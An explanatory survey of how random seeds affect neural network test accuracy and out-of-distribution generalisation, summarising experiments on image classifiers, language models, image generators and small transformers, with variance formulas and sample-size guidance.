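Changing the seed usually moves test accuracy by a few tenths of a percentage point for a standard image classifier that has finished training. Most of that variation comes from the limited size of the test set, and the same networks would score almost equally on a much larger one. The seed affects underlying performance more when training is short or unstable, when the test data differ from the training data, and in some image generators.

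### Searching through ten thousand seeds

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 10,000 seeds. Each seed fixed all the random choices in a run, including the starting weights and the order of the data. To afford so many runs, Picard limited each to 30 seconds, then used a longer recipe on 500 seeds to check the result:

| Training time | Seeds | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
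|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 10,000 | 90.02% | 0.23 points | 89.01% | 90.83% |
| 1 minute | 500 | 90.70% | 0.20 points | 90.14% | 91.41% |

The best of the 10,000 seeds beat the worst by 1.8 percentage points, a gap that Picard says computer-vision researchers would widely accept as a real improvement. Ten thousand draws from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would typically range from about 89.1% to 90.9%, so the extremes mostly reflect the number of seeds tried. Two seeds picked at random would differ by about a quarter of a point on average.

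Training for longer did little to reduce the spread, which stopped narrowing once accuracy levelled off. Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others, and worried that researchers search for them unintentionally. Someone who keeps adjusting and rerunning a method is also trying new random draws. Major computer-vision conferences also receive more than 10,000 submissions a year, and reviewers tend to pick those with the best scores.

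Picard also tried 50 seeds on each of three ImageNet classifiers and found standard deviations of about 0.1 points. Those networks started from pretrained weights, so the result probably understates the variation in training from scratch.

### Lucky seeds on new test images

A seed that scores well on one test set may have produced a better network, or the network may just happen to suit those images. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, set out to separate the two. Jordan trained a similar ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times at each of four lengths, one of which was no training at all:

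| Epochs | Standard deviation of test accuracy | Gap between best and worst run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 points | 13.2 points |
| 4 | 0.56 points | 6.6 points |
| 16 | 0.19 points | 1.7 points |
| 64 | 0.15 points | 1.4 points |

After 64 epochs the average accuracy was 94.42%, and the luckiest networks passed 95%, which means at least a tenth fewer errors than average.

Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. If some seeds produce better networks, the networks that do well on one half should also do well on the other. They did after four epochs of training, but after 64 epochs the correlation had almost disappeared. The best network on the first half was no better than average on the second. The top quarter of networks on the first half, which must have led the average there by roughly a quarter of a point, led by only 0.02 points on the second.

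Choosing the best of many seeds by test accuracy is therefore a way of overfitting the test set, at least for this kind of training. The same evidence also weakens Picard's idea that some seeds are intrinsically better. Longer training doesn't remove the spread in accuracy on a fixed test set, but that spread is a very poor guide to how the networks will do on new images.

### Why a test set exaggerates the differences

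Most test images are easy enough that nearly every network gets them right, and a few are so hard or so badly labelled that nearly every network gets them wrong. The variation comes from images in between. Let εᵢ be the share of training runs that get image i wrong. If an error on one image tells us nothing about errors on the others, the variance of accuracy on n images is

variance = (1/n²) · Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

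An image contributes the most to the sum, 0.25, when half of the networks get it right, and nothing when they all do. Suppose that getting an image right was a coin flip for 840 of 10,000 test images, and that the networks agreed on all the rest. The sum would be 210, so the number of errors would have a standard deviation of √210, or 14.5 images, which is 0.145 percentage points of accuracy.

Real error rates vary more than this, but Jordan's measured rates give the same total. The formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points after 64 epochs, and the observed value was 0.149.

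The networks' errors on different images were close to independent. In one pair of images, 36.2% of the networks classified the first correctly and 60.7% classified the second correctly. If the errors were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. Of the roughly 50 million possible pairs, only five differed from the expected value by more than two percentage points.

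A network that was better overall would do slightly better across all the images at once, which would push the variance above the formula's prediction. The excess therefore measures how much the networks differ in quality:

true variance ≈ observed variance − variance predicted from independent errors

With the rounded figures, the true standard deviation after 64 epochs is √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.034 points. Jordan's estimate is 0.033. After four epochs, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.22 points and the observed one is 0.56, which leaves a true standard deviation of about 0.52.

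For problems with two classes, Jordan also derived a rule that needs only the average error rate:

variance ≈ error rate / (2n)

The rule assumes that the runs are calibrated as a group. For example, among images that 30% of the networks label as cats, about 30% should be cats. The rule closely predicted the variation on 511 two-class tasks made by regrouping the CIFAR-10 classes. At an error rate of 5%, it gives a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points on 10,000 test images and 0.5 on 1,000. Seeds are therefore likely to look more important than they are when the test set is small.

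### When seeds do change quality

Short training is the clearest exception, but unstable training has a similar effect. When Jordan doubled the learning rate from its best value, the true variance rose about fivefold. The change was barely visible in the test scores, whose observed standard deviation rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points.

Jordan also fine-tuned two pretrained language models 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The true standard deviation was 0.21 points for BERT-base, the smaller model, and 2.08 points for BERT-large, which is known for unstable fine-tuning. Choosing a good BERT-large run by its validation score would therefore give a genuinely better model.

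Accuracy varies more between seeds when the test data differ in kind from the training data. Across 1,000 ImageNet classifiers, the true standard deviation of accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary validation photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of objects.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher trains two methods R times each, and each method's accuracy has a standard deviation of s between runs. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of s · √(2/R). For a difference of d to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for taking it seriously, each method needs

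R = 8s²/d²

With s = 0.15 points and d = 0.1 points, each method needs 18 runs. A difference of 0.2 points needs five runs per method, and a difference of 0.05 points needs 72. With the larger spread in Picard's short runs, a difference of 0.1 points would need about 42 runs per method.

If the true difference is exactly 0.1 points, the measured difference will fall below the threshold about half the time with 18 runs per method. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 36 runs per method.

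Running more seeds can't correct for an unrepresentative test set, however, because every run is tested on the same images. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) argue that an ideal comparison would also vary the choice of data and the hyperparameters, but they acknowledge that this takes too much computation.

*We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) examined 85 papers on language processing and found risky uses of seeds in more than half, including relying on one fixed seed and comparing methods by varying only the seed. Bethard recommends tuning the seed like any other setting. Jordan's results support that for unstable fine-tuning, such as BERT-large's, but for a standard classifier trained from scratch, tuning would mostly select seeds that scored well on the validation set by chance.

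### Starting weights or data order?

One seed often controls several random choices, so the results so far don't show how much of the variation comes from the starting weights. Studies that separate these sources of variation have produced conflicting results.

In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) measured how often pairs of networks gave different answers. They found that the starting weights affected this more than the order of the data did, although data order had a larger effect at higher learning rates than at lower ones.

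Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, using a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Two networks disagreed on 7.96% of test images when both their starting weights and data order differed, 7.87% when they shared only the data order, and 5.74% when they shared only the starting weights. Average accuracy stayed between 91.5% and 91.8% throughout. According to Jordan, however, Bouthillier and colleagues found that the data order had the larger effect.

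The experiments in which Summers and Dinneen gave each source its own seed offer a way out of the dispute. Each row comes from 100 runs of a 14-layer ResNet:

| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy | Disagreement between two networks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 points | 10.6% |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
| Rounding in the graphics processor | 0.22 points | 10.5% |
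| All four | 0.26 points | 10.7% |
| One starting weight, by the smallest possible amount | 0.21 points | 10.6% |

If the four sources contributed independently, their variances would add and the combined standard deviation would be about 0.47 points. The measured value was 0.26, barely more than each source produced alone. Even changing a single weight produced nearly as much variation.

Summers and Dinneen conclude that the variation comes from training itself, which amplifies any difference between runs. In one pair of networks that differed by this tiny change, the original had 30.85% accuracy after three epochs and the altered copy had 41.27%, although their final accuracies were almost equal. The same change didn't alter any of the test predictions of a linear classifier, whose loss has a single lowest value that training always approaches. Adding one hidden layer to the classifier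 brought the instability back.

On this view, any single source of randomness can cause nearly all of the variation, so it is a mistake to ask what percentage the starting weights cause.

Jordan repeated the test with 4,000 runs per setting and found that the spread in test accuracy depends on how long training lasts. After four epochs, varying only the starting weights gave a standard deviation of 0.38 points, compared with 0.45 when everything varied. After 64 epochs, the standard deviations were 0.158 and 0.160. In runs of 128 epochs, multiplying one starting weight by 1.001 made two networks disagree on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds.

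Some of the conflict could arise because small differences seem to need time, or large enough steps, to grow. In Bhojanapalli and colleagues' experiment, rounding in the graphics processor alone produced a disagreement of only 3.7%, less than half of the full amount, so tiny differences hadn't grown to their full size by the end of training. In such a case, larger differences in the starting weights can still have a visible effect. Fort and colleagues' finding that data order matters more at higher learning rates also fits this explanation. But nobody has rerun these experiments with matching training recipes, so it remains a plausible guess.

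### When small changes stop mattering

Kwok and colleagues tested how long this extreme sensitivity lasts. They trained two copies of a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and varied when during training they made a small change to one of them, again keeping everything else identical. They checked whether the two copies had reached the same solution by blending their final weights in different proportions. If the loss of a blend rises well above that of the two networks, a barrier separates them.

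At the start of training, changing the weights by 0.01% of their starting size was enough to produce a large barrier. The same change made 0.5% of the way through training produced a much smaller one. Halfway through training, only changes as large as 10% of the starting size still produced a barrier. A longer learning-rate warm-up and a wider, shallower network both made training more stable, but even together they didn't remove the sensitivity at the start.

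Kwok and colleagues reordered the hidden units of one copy to match the other as closely as they could, and the barrier didn't shrink, so the two copies differed by more than the order of their units.

Summers and Dinneen kept training identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs, and final accuracy still varied almost as much as when runs differed from the start. This seems to contradict the idea of a brief sensitive period, but their runs received new random differences at every step after epoch 50, while Kwok's copies received a single small perturbation. Training can therefore become robust to one small perturbation long before it is robust to continual ones. The studies also used different measures, and two networks can differ in accuracy without a barrier between them.

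Starting weights are special in this respect only because training is most sensitive to small changes at the start. A change to the first batch of data comes at the same point, and Jordan found that altering only that batch had a similar effect to altering one starting weight.

### Fifty language models

The experiments so far mostly used small image classifiers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained from ten seeds on about 300 billion tokens of English text. The seed determined both the starting weights and the make-up of the training batches, so the runs can't separate the effects of the two.

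Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds. Only two of their 50 runs stood out, both of models with 410 million parameters. In those runs, the loss spiked during training and accuracy dropped suddenly. Statistics of the weights, such as their norm and variance, began to look unusual long before accuracy fell. But reliably predicting a run's final performance took about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, too late to save much computing time.

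Models trained with different seeds again had similar accuracy but gave different answers. The researchers measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and found that it settled at about 0.5. On a test with four options per question and evenly spread answers, two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, and a kappa of 0.5 would mean they agree on 62.5%.

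Ten seeds per size show that bad runs happen but are too few to estimate how often. These models are also small by current standards.

### Image generators

Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, found more lasting differences between seeds in models that generate images. The usual score for these models is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and a lower score is better. Dufour and colleagues trained 25 copies of an image generator on ImageNet and scored each copy ten times, using 50,000 newly generated images each time.

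The average FID was 34.74. Its standard deviation was 0.137 when the same model generated new images and 0.438 when the model was retrained, about three times as large. A lucky model keeps most of its advantage when it generates new images, unlike Jordan's lucky classifiers, which lost theirs on new test images. The seed therefore has a real effect on the model. The scores don't directly measure generalisation, though, because the generated images were compared with the training images.

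Dufour and colleagues also separated the sources of randomness. This kind of generator learns from images mixed with random noise, and training draws fresh noise at every step, which adds a source that classifiers don't have:

| What varied between training runs | Standard deviation of FID |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.438 |
| Training noise | 0.336 |
| Starting weights | 0.294 |
| Data order | 0.221 |
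| Only rounding in the hardware | 0.047 |

The sources of variation overlap, since adding the variances from noise, weights and data order would give a standard deviation of about 0.50. Their ranking is also less certain than it looks, because 25 runs give each standard deviation only to within about 14%.

In the last row, rounding errors made the final weights differ by about 5% to 6% of their norm, yet the scores hardly changed. The pattern that Summers and Dinneen found in classifiers, where any tiny difference grows into the full variation, therefore doesn't extend to every model and measure.

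Dufour and colleagues then tested whether good starting weights stay good when the data order and training noise change. They combined ten sets of starting weights with 15 pairings of data order and training noise. Averaged over the pairings, the ten sets scored between 34.49 and 35.27. The best set came first in only five of the 15 pairings, and most sets ranked in the top three at least once and in the bottom three at least once. Some starting weights are slightly better on average, but the best of ten under one data order will not reliably be the best under another.

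The variation between seeds persisted with more computing power, with a standard deviation of roughly 1% to 2% of the FID (median 1.3%) across four model sizes and up to two million training steps. In the largest model, the best seed needed only one million steps to reach the score that the worst seed reached after two million. A paper that compared one run of each method could therefore report that its own method doubled training speed when the difference came only from the seed.

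Dufour and colleagues advise treating any difference in FID below about 2% as inconclusive unless several training runs support it. With a standard deviation of 1.3%, each method needs four runs under the earlier formula for a 2% difference to reach two standard errors, and 14 runs for a 1% difference.

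## Can networks that score alike on familiar data generalise differently to unfamiliar data because of their seeds?

Yes, the seed can determine which rule a network learns, at least on small tasks where the training data fit more than one rule. Networks can then score perfectly on familiar data but follow different rules on unfamiliar data. In the clearest experiment, only the starting weights differed between runs, and only some of the networks could sort long lists. Most other studies varied the order of the training data as well as the starting weights.

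### When the training data leave a choice

Networks trained from different seeds can have similar accuracy on ordinary test data but differ much more on unfamiliar data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on in-distribution test data. Neither the data nor the test then distinguishes between these models, so arbitrary details such as the seed can determine which one training produces.

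D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a standard epidemic model with two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the number of days they stay infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. The pair β = 0.3 and D = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does the pair β = 0.7 and D = 2. But with the first pair about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and with the second about 5%. When they fitted such a model by gradient descent, its forecast depended on the starting value of D.

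They found a similar ambiguity in a network that keeps its random first-layer weights and trains only the second layer. If the network and the data set are both very large, any two draws of the first layer give the same error on familiar data. Yet a small shift of the inputs can triple one network's error and leave the other's almost unchanged. The difference comes from the starting weights alone, but this is a worst case because the shift has to be tailored to one network's weights.

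D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet with different seeds. They tested them on ordinary validation images, on strongly corrupted versions of those images, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show everyday objects in varied settings:

| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
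| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

Most of the 2.4-point spread on pixelated images must reflect real differences between the networks, not the limited size of the test set. If the networks made independent errors on 50,000 images, the standard deviation at this accuracy would be at most 0.18 points. The networks' accuracy on ordinary images was a poor guide to these differences. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the data order.

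Other failures on unfamiliar data come from misleading patterns in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Those marks predicted cancer in the training images, so retraining from another seed would probably produce the same fault. When a procedure is underspecified, by contrast, some runs may fail and others succeed, and a researcher who trains only one network can't see that difference.

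### Two ways to sort a list

In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the starting weights by giving every network the same training data in the same order. They trained small transformers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers. Each network reads the list and then a separator token, and outputs the numbers one at a time from smallest to largest. At each step it has to find the smallest number in the list larger than the one it just produced.

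The transformers had two layers with one attention head each. They received no information about each token's position, which could have limited them to lists of the training length. Every batch contained 4,096 newly generated lists, so the networks could not succeed by memorising examples. Training continued for 60,000 steps, long after the networks had begun to sort every training list correctly.

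A single attention layer is enough for this task, so Gatmiry and colleagues checked whether each trained network used its second one. They used ablation, which means removing part of a network and measuring what still works. Without the second layer's attention, nearly all the networks either still sorted every list or got almost none right. Removing the first layer's attention broke all of them.

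Gatmiry and colleagues call the networks single-stage if they don't need the second attention layer and two-stage if they do. Both types sorted lists of 16 numbers perfectly. On longer lists, the two-stage networks remained almost perfect and the single-stage networks failed.

### Why only one solution handles longer lists

The numbers in longer lists are closer together. If a list contains K different numbers between 1 and N, the average gap between neighbouring values is (N + 1)/(K + 1). With numbers up to 256, the average gap is about 15 in a list of 16 and about 2 in a list of 128. A list of 256 contains every number, so all its gaps are 1.

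A single-stage network has trouble with small gaps between numbers. Its attention picks out several numbers slightly larger than the current one, and Gatmiry and colleagues think the later parts of the network then select one of them. At the training length, about 3.6 numbers received more than 4% of the attention at each step. In lists eight times as long, the count rose to 8.7, which leaves more candidates to tell apart.

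Single-stage networks also performed poorly on short lists of consecutive numbers, so small gaps between numbers can cause errors even when the list length is familiar. Such lists almost never occur in training. An ordinary test set therefore contains almost none of the cases that would distinguish the two types of network.

In two-stage networks, the first layer mostly handles small gaps and the second mostly handles large ones. After Gatmiry and colleagues removed the second layer's attention, many two-stage networks still chose the right number when the gap was 1. In another test, they forced one layer to attend to a number they chose and checked whether the network then produced that number. Redirecting the second layer almost always worked when the gap was large. Redirecting the first layer, while leaving its signal to the second layer unchanged, worked less often as the gap grew.

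The first layer also seems to set an upper limit on the second layer's search. If the current number is 250 and the researchers make the first layer attend to 270, the second usually attends to a number between the two. This could explain why, at average gaps, the second layer attended most to the correct number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first. Gatmiry and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation because the pattern does not hold at very small gaps, which are the most common in very long lists.

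### Choosing the solution through the starting scale

When both layers started at the same scale, the random draw decided which solution a network learned. Gatmiry and colleagues then made one layer's starting weights slightly larger and trained 100 networks per condition, each from a different draw:

| Starting scale of layer 1 | Starting scale of layer 2 | Two-stage networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
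| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |

Someone who wants a network that handles longer lists could train several at equal initial scales and keep one that works, or could avoid relying on a lucky seed by initialising the second layer at a slightly larger scale. That change pushed all 100 networks the same way, which shows that the starting weights do more here than supply random noise for training to amplify.

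Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the layer with larger starting weights develops useful structure first because it receives larger gradients. If the first layer learns to sort before the second contributes, little error remains to train the second. This fits the finding that the second layer of a single-stage network almost never attends to the number the network is about to produce.

Changing both scales together had a less predictable effect. At very small scales, each solution appeared about half the time, and at very large ones almost every network was single-stage. In between, some scales produced more two-stage networks and others more single-stage ones, with no simple trend. Steering also had a small drawback. When the second layer's initial weights were too large, some two-stage networks relied too heavily on that layer and did worse on long lists.

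Task difficulty and network width also affected the result. Nearly all networks were single-stage when the numbers ran up to 64, and most were two-stage when they ran up to 512. With numbers up to 256, increasing the length of each token's embedding from 32 to 80 reduced the share of two-stage networks from 100% to zero. A starting scale that works for one network may therefore not work for another.

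The failure also depends on the architecture. When each layer had two attention heads, all the networks handled longer lists, including the single-stage ones. In networks with four layers and one head per layer, none of 50 runs relied on the first layer alone when all layers started at the same scale. When the other three layers started at half that scale, 14 runs relied on the first layer alone, and those 14 failed on longer lists.

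### The simpler solution is sometimes better

Gatmiry and colleagues also trained the same kind of transformer to find the smallest of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, this time allowing repeats. Some networks again used one attention layer and others used both, but now the networks that used one did better on longer lists. If using one layer is the simpler solution, this result supports the common expectation that simpler solutions generalise better, while the sorting result contradicts it.

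The two solutions fail on different inputs. Two-stage networks made more errors when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists get longer. Single-stage networks had more trouble with repeated numbers. Attention gives each item a weight proportional to e^a, where a is the item's score. If n copies of the second-smallest number each score a₂, the minimum receives more attention than all the copies together only if its own score a₁ satisfies

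a₁ − a₂ > ln n

With 10 copies, the scores have to differ by more than 2.3. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the extra layer helps a network make such sharp distinctions, although they studied this task in less detail than sorting.

The third task was to repeatedly subtract the largest coin that fits into a sum of money. Networks that relied more on the second layer tended to handle larger sets of coins better, but the relationship was weaker than in sorting, and many networks fell between the two types. In sorting and minimum-finding, the solution that did worse on longer lists made its errors on inputs that become more common as lists grow.

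### Runs that waver between grammatical rules

Some language tasks also allow a choice between rules. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained transformers from scratch to turn artificial English statements into questions. For example, "The cat does watch the birds that do sing" becomes "Does the cat watch the birds that do sing?" A network could get this example right by learning either to move the first auxiliary verb to the front, which is a linear rule, or to move the auxiliary of the main clause, which is the hierarchical rule of English grammar.

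The two rules give different results for "The cat that doesn't sleep does watch the birds". The hierarchical rule moves "does", while the linear rule moves "doesn't" and produces nonsense. The training questions never included such cases. All the networks reached 100% accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence. On the unfamiliar kind, the hierarchical rule scores 100% and the linear rule 0%.

Qin and colleagues trained 50 networks on each of several data sets. Most of the data sets included statements to copy as well as questions, and the copied statements strongly influenced which rule a network learned. No network learned the hierarchical rule from data without copied statements that had a clause in the middle, like "that doesn't sleep". When such statements dominated, most networks learned it. When the data mixed statements with and without such clauses, different seeds led to different rules.

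In some runs, accuracy on unfamiliar sentences kept swinging up and down during training and never settled, while accuracy on familiar ones stayed perfect. The measured generalisation of such a run depends partly on when training stops. In experiments that varied the mix of copied statements, every run that became stable ended at either 0% or 100% accuracy on unfamiliar sentences.

More varied data made the outcome less dependent on the seed. When the copied statements all had a clause in the middle but together used only 5 to 20 grammatical structures, training was often unstable. With 50 or more structures, the networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule. The seed changed both the starting weights and the data order in these experiments, so the results can't show which of the two led a network to learn one rule rather than the other.

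### Varying starting weights and data order separately

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, did separate them. They trained 270 transformers to judge whether a string of brackets was valid. The training examples fitted two rules. One accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other accepts only strings whose brackets are properly nested. "(())" satisfies both rules and "(()" satisfies neither. Strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers but is not properly nested, appeared only in the out-of-distribution test.

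The 270 networks covered 18 combinations of depth, number of attention heads and weight decay. For each combination, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues used every pairing of five seeds for the starting weights and three for the data order. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings.

Many networks fell into clusters according to how they classified the unfamiliar strings. One group accepted nearly all of the strings, in effect following the counting rule, and another rejected most of them, as the nesting rule requires. A third accepted any string that began with an opening bracket, although a network that used this shortcut on familiar strings could not have scored so well.

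The seeds didn't cause all of this clustering. Every network in the shortcut group had one layer and no weight decay, and no one-layer network learned the nesting rule. Isolating the effect of the seeds requires comparing networks with the same settings. In those comparisons, changing only the starting weights and changing only the data order had similar effects on out-of-distribution accuracy. Either change often shifted accuracy by at least ten percentage points, and the largest shifts exceeded 90.

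Starting weights can therefore change which rule a network learns, but on this task they had no special influence. Gatmiry and colleagues kept the data order fixed, so their experiment doesn't show whether changing it would have switched as many networks between sorting methods.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues could often identify the rule without using unfamiliar strings. They looked for attention heads that consistently distinguished the places where nesting broke down. Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% scored above 50% on the unfamiliar strings. The method missed about a third of the networks that scored that well. The heads didn't always cause the good performance, since flattening the attention in networks with one type of head made them follow the nesting rule more closely.

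### Two peaks instead of one average

If some seeds lead to success and others to failure, the average accuracy over seeds may not be close to that of any actual network. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each network size. At many sizes, the accuracies formed two separate groups, one high and one low. Each seed again set both the starting weights and the data order.

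Larger networks were generally more likely to be in the high group. Zhao and colleagues use this to explain why an ability can seem to appear suddenly as networks grow. Suppose the chance of success rises from 40% to 60% between two sizes. A researcher who trains one network of each size may see the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed, and conclude that the larger size was necessary, even though either network could have succeeded or failed.

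Marking an answer wrong if a single digit is wrong can exaggerate small differences, so Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on each answer's worst token. The two groups still appeared on this measure, which varies smoothly, so strict scoring alone did not produce them.

They found the same split in the question-formation task with 80 seeds per setting. Most six-layer networks scored 100% on unfamiliar sentences, but some scored 0%. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70%, because they applied neither rule consistently.

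A failure of this kind is easy to miss with only a few runs. When Zhao and colleagues trained two-layer networks to count beyond their training length, about a quarter of the runs failed. At that rate, a set of five runs would contain no failures 24% of the time. Reporting a mean and standard deviation would also hide the problem, so the share of runs that fail would be more informative.

Zhao and colleagues extended the test to pretrained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters by resetting their last attention layer and output layer and training them further. With limited multiple-choice data, runs of the smaller model again split into two groups. The split was not visible in the training loss, which had a single smooth peak across seeds. However, most of each model's weights came from earlier training, so this is only indirect evidence about training from scratch.

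### Lasting traces of the starting seed

Even when two networks behave alike, each may retain a trace of its own starting weights. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, first found that untrained transformers strongly favour certain tokens. They fed random sequences of 1,024 tokens to an untrained model with 1.2 billion parameters and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. With one seed, the model predicted the same token for 6% of the sequences, and with another seed it favoured a different token, which it predicted for 10%. If the model chose evenly among all tokens, it would predict each one for about 0.002% of the sequences.

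They trace this to activation functions that treat positive and negative numbers differently. ReLU, for example, never gives a negative output, so the signals from two unrelated inputs come out partly aligned. In a simplified network without normalisation, their average similarity rises from 0 to 1/π, or about 0.32, after one layer. Attention averages signals over the sequence, which strengthens the part they share. The random weights determine the direction of that shared part, and therefore which tokens the model favours.

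To see whether any of this survives training, Li, Tong and colleagues trained 12-layer models from four seeds on about 10 billion tokens of web text. They took the internal units that responded most strongly to random inputs and tested whether these units' responses were more correlated between models than chance would allow. Each trained model matched its own untrained version but not one from another seed. All four models had trained on the same data in the same order, so the match came from the starting weights.

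The trace is real but weak, and even a weak correlation is easy to detect with enough inputs. With 10,000 random sequences, an ordinary correlation has a standard error of about 0.01, so a correlation of 0.05 would be easy to detect even though it would explain only 0.25% of the variation in a unit's response.

The test also uses meaningless sequences, and training puts little pressure on the network to change its responses to them. A trace of the initialisation in those responses can be harmless, just as a starting weight that survives linear regression does little harm if its input hardly varies in real use. Similarly, *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization* tested only whether differences in accuracy disappear, and a network could pass that test while keeping a detectable trace of its initialisation.

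Li, Tong and colleagues did not test whether their four seeds led to different accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. A trace identifies where a model came from, and a model could carry one just as easily whether it learned the right rule or the wrong one. To show that traces matter for generalisation, researchers would need to train many networks and find that differences in the trace predict differences in out-of-distribution accuracy, as the attention patterns did for the bracket rules.

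## How much of good generalisation is already present in the random starting point?

Random weights tend to produce simple functions, at least in ReLU networks. A network found by drawing weights at random until they fit the training data therefore usually does better than chance on new data. In most direct comparisons, gradient descent from a suitable starting scale does better still, and by a wide margin when there are few training examples.

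The idea is that the distribution of starting weights already makes some functions more likely than others, and that trained networks keep this bias. The bias depends more on the architecture and on the scale and structure of the starting weights than on any particular draw. This doesn't mean that an untrained network makes useful predictions.

### Why simple functions come up more often

Suppose a single unit has two on/off inputs and outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and 0 otherwise. There are 16 ways to assign outputs to its four possible input combinations. If all 16 were equally likely, the two that ignore the inputs (always 0 and always 1) would come up 12.5% of the time. But when w₁, w₂ and b are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, those two come up about 55% of the time. The rule "exactly one input is on" never comes up, because no single unit of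 this kind can compute it.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, did a similar count for a network with seven on/off inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one output. It has 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them. They drew up to ten billion sets of random weights and counted how often each function appeared. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to

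1 / (88.7 · r)

This gives the most common function a probability of about 1%. If all the functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The common functions were also simple, in that a compression program could shorten their lists of 128 outputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but that figure comes from extending the formula far beyond the probabilities that can be measured with ten billion draws.

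The preference for simple functions also holds among random networks that fit the training data. Suppose a random network has a probability of 10⁻⁶ of computing a simple rule and 10⁻²⁰ of computing each of many memorising functions. Among the networks that fit the data, the simple rule is still more likely than all the memorising functions combined, unless more than 10¹⁴ of those functions fit too. Each new two-class example rules out about half of the memorising functions that still fit, so 47 more examples would cut their number by a factor of about 10¹⁴.

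None of this helps if the true rule is complicated. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained their network on more complex target functions, its error on new inputs rose.

Simple functions are common partly because they leave many weights free. Suppose every weight in a large network has only two possible values. A rule that requires specific values for 50 weights and leaves the rest free takes up 2⁻⁵⁰ of all possible settings, while a memorising solution that requires specific values for 200 takes up only 2⁻²⁰⁰.

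Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a version of this argument for ReLU networks with continuous weights. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d can reproduce the true labels. Now choose a larger network, of width W and depth D, uniformly at random from all the weight settings within fixed limits that fit n training examples. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which it misses the true value by more than a set tolerance is at most about

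w · d · W · D / n

leaving out constants and logarithms. With w = 5, d = 2, W = 1,000 and D = 5, the top of the fraction is 50,000, although the large network has roughly 4 million weights.

The guarantee is much weaker when some labels are wrong. If a fixed share ε of the labels is corrupted, the bound becomes about W · ε, so for a width of 1,000 it gives no useful limit once one label in 1,000 is wrong. The theorem also describes uniform random sampling, so it doesn't show what gradient descent adds.

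### The preference depends on the network

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, found that not every architecture favours simple functions. They gave networks random weights, computed their outputs over a grid of inputs, and broke the resulting pattern into waves. Their main measure of complexity was the average frequency:

complexity = Σ (strength of wave × its frequency) / Σ (strength of wave)

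A pattern that combines a wave of strength 8 at frequency 1 with one of strength 2 at frequency 5 has a complexity of 1.8. Two other measures, one based on polynomials and one on compression, gave similar results.

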